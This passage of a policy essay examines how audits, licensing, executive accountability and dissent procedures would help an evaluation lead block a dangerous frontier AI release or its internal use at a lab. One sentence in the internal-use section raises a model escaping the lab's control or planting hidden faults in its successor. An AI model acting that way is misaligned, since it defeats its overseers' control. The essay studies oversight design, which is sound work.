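The signature in Illinois has much less force than the one on a listed company's accounts. A developer can release models all year without it and doesn't have to withdraw any of them after an unfavourable report. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a developer breaks its own framework. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that made some accountants slow to challenge their clients.

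There is no evidence yet on how these audits will work. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives people roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

A bill in Congress would give outside checkers more influence. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties (Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would require annual compliance audits much like those in Illinois. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

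Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the verifier would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate and whether the developer followed them. At least every six months, it would send its findings to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

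The bill therefore makes a licence part of AI oversight, but the verifier holds it instead of the engineer. The government would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a proper remedy. This gives the verifier a strong reason to put warnings in writing, since it could lose its whole business by keeping quiet. Auditors, by contrast, often lost the client when they exposed a corporate fraud.

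The same rule could lead verifiers to warn about everything, which would make the important warnings harder to notice. The bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, so how careful they are would depend heavily on the government's willingness to revoke licences. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending in a House committee in September.

### An executive who answers personally

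After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to hold senior bankers responsible for decisions that many people had shared. The UK responded in 2016 with the Senior Managers Regime. Regulators must approve a bank's most senior people before they start, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in an executive's area, regulators can fine or ban that executive for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. An executive whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can also go to prison.

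If a law made one named executive answerable for each release, a subordinate's warning would make the executive's position riskier. If the lead wrote to him that the model had failed a required test, and he released it anyway, her letter would be strong evidence that he had not taken reasonable steps. Her warning would have this effect even if she had no licence or veto.

One British case closely resembles a release decision. In April 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that was not ready, and many could not use their accounts properly. In April 2023, the bank's regulator fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the main supplier was prepared for the move.

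Regulators have also used the regime to protect people who object. In 2018, they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter criticising a colleague. Barclays also cut his bonus, but he kept his job.

Penalties like these are rare, and TSB's customers waited five years for the one against Abarca. Supporters argue that the regime works mainly by making executives more careful. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said it had improved individuals' behaviour. But the firms were answering their own regulator, and their reports of better behaviour do not show that decisions became safer.

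Fines of this size would have little effect on an AI executive. Suppose releasing a model on time raises the value of his shares by $2 million, and ignoring a written warning carries a 5% chance of punishment. A fine like Abarca's, about $100,000, would have an expected cost of only $5,000. The punishment would have to cost him $40 million to cancel out the gain. A lifetime ban from the industry might come close to that, so the regulator's power to remove an executive matters far more than its fines.

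A named executive also can't easily pass the risk to someone else. At Thiokol, managers who wanted to launch Challenger could find another official to sign. Under a British-style regime, the responsible executive would still have to answer for the decision even if he asked a more compliant evaluator to clear the model.

### A right to record dissent and get an answer

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, has formal procedures for employees who disagree with its decisions. An employee can refuse to concur with a draft decision and write down her reasons. Managers must respond in writing, and the exchange stays with the file. Once the agency has taken a position, she can submit a "differing professional opinion". A small panel, including someone chosen from names she suggests, reviews it, and a senior manager decides. She can appeal that decision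 to a higher level.

These procedures have sometimes changed the agency's work, but slowly. In the early 1990s, the NRC engineer Joram Hopenfeld warned that damaged tubes in steam generators could be more dangerous than the agency assumed. In 2001, the NRC's independent advisory committee found merit in several of his concerns, and the agency added research on them to its plans. An answer that takes ten years may still be useful for a reactor, which can run for decades, but AI labs replace their models far sooner.

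Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, had less success. In 2013, he filed a dissent arguing that the plant did not meet the terms of its licence because newly studied earthquake faults could shake it harder than its designers had allowed for. The panel disagreed with him, he lost his appeal in 2014, and the plant kept running. He may have been wrong, so his loss does not show that the procedure failed. He received a reasoned decision from people who had not made the original one.

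Some NRC employees who used these procedures have said it harmed their careers, even though the agency officially encourages dissent. Managers at an AI lab would have stronger reasons to resent a dissent or answer it carelessly, because a lab, unlike a regulator such as the NRC, has competitors and products to launch.

A lab could adopt such a procedure without waiting for a new law. At OpenAI, it would give staff a deadline and an appeal for safety concerns, which they now lack. The written dissent and reply would also create a record, which is missing from most disputes at AI labs. If the law also made executives personally answerable, they would have to consider how a regulator might later view their replies.

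### The release in two weeks

The table shows how these arrangements would apply to the evaluation lead if she followed the joint software engineering code, a licensing law required her signature before release, and the House bill had passed.

| Arrangement | What she must do | What she may do | What she can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A code alone | Refuse to approve the model and disclose the danger | Judge which outside authority, if any, is appropriate | Nothing, since a colleague can approve it |
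| Lab policy and California law | Report the breach internally, if her lab's policy requires it, as Anthropic's does | Report to the state attorney general and probably refuse to help with the release | Nothing directly |
| Licence with a required signature | Refuse to sign | Report a colleague who signs improperly to the board | The release, unless another licensed person may sign |
| Illinois audit | Nothing new | Report to the state and answer the auditor's questions | Nothing before the release |
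| House bill | Nothing new | Give evidence to the verifier | The release, if the verifier and the commerce secretary find an imminent risk |
| Answerable executive | Nothing new | Warn the executive in writing | Nothing, but he risks his career |
| Recorded dissent | Nothing new | File a dissent and appeal | Nothing, unless the release has to wait for an answer |

Audits, answerable executives and dissent procedures mostly leave the lead's own duties unchanged. They strengthen her objection if she raises it, but she could stay silent without breaking any new rule. A lawmaker relying on them would need to add a duty to escalate, such as requiring her to send the executive any failed test result.

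California law protects the lead better than it protects the public from the release. She is a covered employee because she is responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, explains that covered employees can sue over retaliation, seek a court order and recover their legal fees. Such an order could protect her job, but it would not delay the model's release. The lab would face a civil penalty for breaking its framework, probably long after the release.

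The executives could also avoid breaking the framework by removing the promise to test the safeguards, releasing the model, and publishing the change with a justification within 30 days. The lead would then have no breach to report, although the model would be just as dangerous. She could still report a substantial danger to the public, but she would have to prove it without a broken promise to point to. An Illinois auditor would face the same difficulty, because the audit mainly checks whether the lab followed its own framework. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring a delay of, say, 60 days before any weakening of a framework applied to a new model.

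The House bill avoids this problem because the verifier would judge whether the safeguards were adequate, regardless of the framework. But unless the risk was imminent, the process would be too slow. After concluding that its earlier approval no longer held, the verifier would have seven days to send a new report. The lab would then have 21 days to send the government its response and the verifier's opinion of that response. The process could take 28 days, and the model would have been public for the last 14.

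For an imminent risk, the deadline is 72 hours, and an emergency order would take effect as soon as the lab received it. If the lead convinced the verifier by the end of the first week, the commerce secretary could have about four days left to act. He would still have to be willing to suspend a major American company's product based on a disputed test.

Another weakness of the Illinois law, for the lead, is that the auditor is not on the list of those to whom covered employees may safely report. The auditor is entitled to see the documents it reasonably needs and might well ask her about them. But if she approached the auditor on her own initiative, the lab could argue that the law did not protect her. Adding auditors to the list would be a simple fix.

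A required signature is the only arrangement here that lets her stop the release without persuading anyone. It is weaker if the executives can ask any licensed employee to sign, because they would look for one who trusted the patch. A law could prevent this by requiring the signature of whoever led the evaluation, and by making the lab tell the regulator if it replaced her, much as listed companies must announce a change of auditor.

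A veto also has drawbacks. The lead may be mistaken, and the patch may work. Delaying a good model could deprive people of useful medical or security tools, and one cautious person could cause such delays repeatedly. A quick appeal to independent experts would reduce the harm. In this case, the experts could order the lab to repeat the test, which might take only a few days.

### The same model used only inside the lab

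Now suppose the executives respond to the lead's objection by cancelling the release and keeping the model for internal coding and research. Outsiders could no longer misuse it directly, but it could still escape the lab's control, someone could steal its weights, or it could introduce hidden faults into the next model. The lead thinks the model is not safe enough for internal use either.

The lead may never be asked for her approval, because researchers often start using a model while it is still in training, and more join in as it improves. Illinois requires a developer's framework to cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally", but doesn't define "extensively". If the lead objected that extensive use had begun without a proper review, her managers could reply that the lab was still running a trial.

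A professional bound only by an ethics code must still refuse if asked to approve a dangerous model, and she must disclose the danger. She may go to an outside authority, but she cannot stop the model's release or use, and the public is less likely to support her because it has never heard of the model.

Current policies and California law give her somewhat more. Her lab's framework must cover internal use, so she must report a breach if her employer's policy requires it, and she may also tell the attorney general. She still can't stop the internal use, and a framework may cover it in much less detail than releases.

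A licence might not help. If the law exempted research, as Sharma proposes, nobody would need the lead's signature. She could refuse to work with the model, but her colleagues and the model itself could continue without her. To give her a veto, lawmakers would have to require her signature before a specific event that the lab could not easily disguise, such as giving the model access to the code used to train its successor.

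The Illinois audit covers the framework's rules on internal use, and developers must also send the state a summary of the risks, usually every three months. The lead may report to the state in the meantime. But if the lab began using the model the day after an audit ended, the next auditor might not examine that decision for a year.

The House bill is considerably stronger here. It applies the verifier's duties to internal use as well as releases, and gives the verifier access to staff and systems. The lead would have no new duty, but she could show the verifier her results, and the commerce secretary could suspend the use if the risk was imminent. A suspension order would also normally cover any model made by modifying the original's weights, so the lab could not avoid the order by training the model a little further and renaming it.

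An answerable executive would be responsible for internal use only if his written duties included it. If they did, the lead could warn him as she would before a release. But he would have less to fear, because a regulator might never learn of the decision, and a fault in a later model would be hard to trace back to it.

Recorded dissent suits internal use better than most of these arrangements because it works inside the lab without a public launch. But the lead needs a decision to dissent from, so the lab would have to write down who had approved the model, for what work and with which safeguards, before giving staff wide access. Anthropic's planned 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research could provide a deadline. Her dissent would automatically delay use if the lab's computer systems withheld access until an independent reviewer had answered it, although executives could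 still order someone to change the settings.
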